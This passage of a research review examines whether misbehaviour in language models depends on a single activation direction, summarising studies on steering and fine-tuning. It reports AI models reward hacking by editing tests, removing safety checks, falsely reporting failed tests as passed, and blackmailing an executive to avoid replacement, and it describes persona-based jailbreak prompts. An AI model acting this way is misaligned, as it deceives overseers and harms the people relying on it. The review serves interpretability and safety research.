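Misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B rose steadily as Drake and Eberstadt restored more components of the medical weight change, up to the 256 largest, so a few components don't account for the whole effect. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction. The same test on insecure code was inconclusive, because the small increase in misalignment also appeared with secure code.

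Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their small medical model, the largest component accounted for an average of 60% of the variance in each matrix's weight change and was 2.3 times as strong as the next. Blocking that component in all 196 matrices reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, but the model gave bad medical advice as reliably as before. The training method probably explains part of the difference. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA, which limits each matrix's change to 16 components, while Drake and Eberstadt changed all the weights.

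A large first component isn't specific to misalignment either. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on financial posts with a right-wing slant, the first component explained 63% of the variance. A component's size is therefore weak evidence of its role, and the blocking experiment is much better evidence.

Many separate weight changes can still strengthen a single activation direction, and Drake and Eberstadt's measurements are consistent with this. The weight change from training on bad medical advice favored the misalignment direction over an unrelated sentiment direction by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Yet the training increased activations along the misalignment direction much more than along an unrelated direction, and far more than training on good medical advice did.

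## Misbehavior that does not come from narrow harmful fine-tuning

Models also misbehave when nobody has fine-tuned them on harmful examples. They cheat on programming tasks they can't solve, resort to blackmail in staged scenarios and encourage vulnerable users to isolate themselves. Steering along a single direction can change these behaviors as much as it changes emergent misalignment. But these directions represent things like desperation, repeated failure or departure from the assistant's role. None of the experiments measures what share of the misbehavior a general misalignment direction accounts for.

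### Reward hacking in training

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by editing the tests a program has to pass. Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to do this. One was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers that cheat on their tests. The other, from OpenAI's o3-mini family, is more relevant here because it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to copy. Its grader did not detect the tampering, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. A model trained the same way with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

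Neither cheating model became broadly misaligned, but both more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have. They also sabotaged oversight more often, for instance by removing safety checks to make a system more efficient.

Directions were measured only in GPT-4o. The toxic persona latent rose less in models trained to cheat than in broadly misaligned models, and the rise is only correlated with the cheating models' misbehavior. Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o to test whether latents could produce misbehavior. A latent for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage the most, and a latent for characters who lie was the second most effective at increasing false claims about tools. The toxic persona latent increased sabotage but not those false claims. Wang and colleagues report no test of removing these latents from the cheating models,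 so the share of those models' misbehavior that depends on any of them is unknown.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues for the finding that reward hacking in training can lead to broader misalignment. That finding is about behavior, so it does not establish whether the misalignment depends on one activation direction, several or none.

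Even harmless training data can increase misbehavior. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse requests and fine-tuned it on ordinary human-written answers. Its misalignment score rose from 7% to as much as three times that. Most of the misaligned answers were of the same few kinds as before the fine-tuning. A shift along a general misalignment direction would probably have produced a wider range of misbehavior, as fine-tuning on bad advice did.

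### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get the direction for an emotion, they took the average activation on its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed some of the variation found in neutral text.

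In one test, the model runs a company's email and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (The final version recognized the scenario as a test too often for its results to be useful.) Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of a typical activation's length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it reduced the rate to zero. Adding "calm" also reduced the rate to zero, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%.

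These experiments tested both producing and suppressing misbehavior, but as with the latents in Gemma 3, the shares attributed to different directions overlap. Subtracting the desperation direction eliminated all of the blackmail, and so did adding the calm direction, perhaps because the two are partly opposites. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations probably contribute to such behavior.

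The other emotions don't fit well on a single good-versus-bad axis. The largest component of the 171 directions separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions and accounts for 26% of the variance, but adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it. The model's reasoning was then confident and showed few moral reservations, whereas it had been frantic when desperation was added.

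Weak steering toward anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening to. The blackmail rate can therefore fall without the model behaving any better.

The best evidence against a single axis is that the same direction can reduce one kind of misbehavior and increase another. Adding the "calm" direction reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more likely to flatter users or give in to them. Subtracting it reduced the flattery but made the model needlessly harsh. If all of this misbehavior lay along one axis, moving the model toward good behavior on that axis should have reduced every kind.

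### Cheating when a task goes badly

Desperation also affects reward hacking. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they added it.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues derived a related direction from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that go either well or badly. None of the stories involves cheating. The direction, which they call "task badness", is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. They used it to steer three open models on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The table shows cheating rates at selected steering strengths. These strengths differ between models, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

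| Model and task | Unsteered | Task badness added | Task badness subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first impossible task | 97% | Not reported | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second impossible task | 41% | 87% | Not reported |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible task | 42% | 56% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b, problems with a forbidden shortcut | 18.7% | 16.5% | 4.0% |

Subtracting the task badness direction removed 60% of the cheating on Qwen's first task, assuming an honest model would never cheat. Subtracting desperation at the same strength removed 34%, and subtracting a random direction had no effect. Subtracting nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, removed 14%. Doubling the strength eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. Cheating serves no purpose once the model treats the tests as passed, so this result is weak evidence about what caused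 the cheating.

The steering was also much stronger than the changes that occur naturally. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its projection onto task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, while the steering changed it by 25% of that length. In the threshold model, the results for the first task imply that a change of 12.5% shifts the tendency to cheat by about one standard deviation. The natural rise of 2.3 percentage points would then shift it by only about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to raise a cheating rate from 34% to 41%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also conclude that natural variation along the direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating, though they think that steering at only one layer understated its role.

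The rise in task badness predicted whether a run cheated or failed honestly, with an AUC of 0.77. The level of task badness was less informative, because 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In gpt-oss, the direction didn't separate cheating from honest failure at all.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the Qwen direction into an emotional part and a remainder. The emotional part had only 34% of the squared length. They then scaled both parts to the same length and subtracted each one separately. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, compared with 70% for the remainder. A part's share of the squared length can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

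*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses activation capping, a gentler intervention that lowers a projection only if it exceeds a set limit. In the original toy model, a cap of 2 would reduce the misaligned activation's projection from 6.2 to 2 and leave the aligned activations unchanged. One of the paper's directions contrasts reasoning in which Qwen3.5-27B decides to cheat with reasoning in which it declines. The model cheated on 27% of programming problems with corrupted tests, and capping reduced this to 3% or lower without a significant loss of programming ability.

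The cap removed at least 89% of the cheating, and unlike subtraction, it can't push an activation far past its normal range. But this is still weak evidence about the cause, because written instructions not to cheat reduced the rate to 2%, and adding a vector optimized to favor honest statements reduced it to zero.

Meek and colleagues found some evidence that their cheating direction is related to dishonesty more broadly. Adding it while the model wrote short stories made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie less often, though the effect was smaller. The experiment used only six story prompts.

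### Traits that barely respond to steering

Researchers tend to study traits they expect they can steer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested a broader set of 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers computed a separate direction for each trait and added it at several strengths. A judge then scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

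A trait counts as "steerable" if its score starts below 70 and steering raises it by at least 10 points, and "natural" if its score starts at 70 or above and steering adds no more than 10. A trait is "intractable" if its score starts low and steering barely changes it, or if the method can't produce a usable direction.

| Domain | Qwen: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
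|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General style and personality | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Work as an agent | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Steering increased exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy the most. It barely changed traits such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, but these started so high that they had little room to increase. Subtracting the directions for these traits would show whether the traits depend on them, but the audit measures only whether adding a direction produces a trait.

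The gpt-oss counts leave out the "evil" trait because the model refused to write the examples that the standard method averages to compute a direction. Zeng and colleagues instead obtained the direction from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked in the original model, although refusals still appeared in the original's reasoning. A model may therefore have a direction even when the usual method fails to find it.

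A psychologist who didn't know the steering results judged ten of the 17 clinical traits undesirable, and all ten were steerable. Each trait had its own direction, so this doesn't show that bad behavior lies on a single axis. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of general traits and found that two steerable traits can weaken each other when combined. That would be surprising if both directions pointed mainly the same way, but the traits may also have weakened because the combined steering was too strong.

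### The Assistant Axis

Outside harmful fine-tuning, the best candidate for a dominant direction is one that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from teachers to ghosts. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, using only answers in which the model had taken on the role, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

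The first component runs from fantastical characters to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants, and the ordinary assistant lies close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the assistant's average activation minus the average for the fully adopted characters. The axis's cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two share at least half their variance.

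Lu and colleagues plot the first component's share of the variance between characters but don't state it in their text. They report that explaining 70% of that variance took four components in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Since the first component is the largest, it must explain at least about 17.5%, 9% and 4%, respectively. On ordinary chat answers, all the components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

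The axis seems to recur across independently built models. Lu and colleagues compared how the characters were arranged along each model's first component, which avoids matching the models' coordinates, and found correlations above 0.92 for every pair of models. This is much better evidence of a shared axis than the attempts to map misalignment directions between model families provide.

The researchers tested whether staying close to the assistant prevents harm, using prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by assigning it a character. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a character. They then capped movement away from the assistant in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

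Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because the rate without a character was so low, the share removed is also about 60%. The result probably overstates the effect somewhat, since the researchers used the same tests to choose the best of many settings. The cap was also near the assistant's average position, so it would have shifted many ordinary answers.

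Steering the models away from the assistant role increased harmful answers only slightly. These prompts already drew harmful answers most of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The result also fits the researchers' view that leaving the role makes harmful behavior possible without directly causing it.

Models can also drift away from the assistant persona when no one is trying to bypass their safeguards. In simulated conversations, this happened most when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one case, Llama's response endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but its response with the cap acknowledged the danger. These examples don't show how much of the harm in such conversations the axis accounts for.

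### Departing from the role and being bad

A demon and an angel are about equally far from the assistant on the Assistant Axis, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across 2,750 conversations per model, a model's position on the axis after its first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. Position therefore explains only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Much of the rest could depend on which character the model is playing.

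The usual way of finding a misalignment direction can mix malice with departure from the assistant's role. Suppose that in a toy model, the first number of an activation measures departure and the second measures malice. The assistant is at (0, 0), a demon at (4, 3) and an angel at (4, −3). The usual method subtracts the assistant's activation from the demon's, which gives (4, 3), and 64% of that direction's squared length comes from departure. The angel's projection onto it is 1.4, higher than the assistant's 0, so the angel would look slightly misaligned.

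Removing departure from the demon leaves (0, 3), with its malice unchanged. This would still stop the harmful answers if the model gives them only when it is both malicious and out of its role. A large effect from limiting departure is therefore not evidence for a dominant axis of good and bad. Subtracting the angel from the demon gives (0, 6), which contains only malice.

Nadaf contrasts reckless speakers with cautious ones, which is closer to comparing a bad character with a good one than to comparing the assistant with other roles. Blocking his persona directions prevented misalignment even without their overlap with the assistant direction, so the misalignment seems to depend on more than departure from the assistant role, at least in that model.

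Models may also misbehave without leaving the Assistant role. Reward hacking typically happens during programming, and Lu and colleagues found that programming conversations kept models close to that role. They didn't measure cheating, but researchers could test this by projecting the activations from cheating runs onto the Assistant Axis. If those runs stay as close to the role as honest runs do, leaving the role can't explain the cheating.
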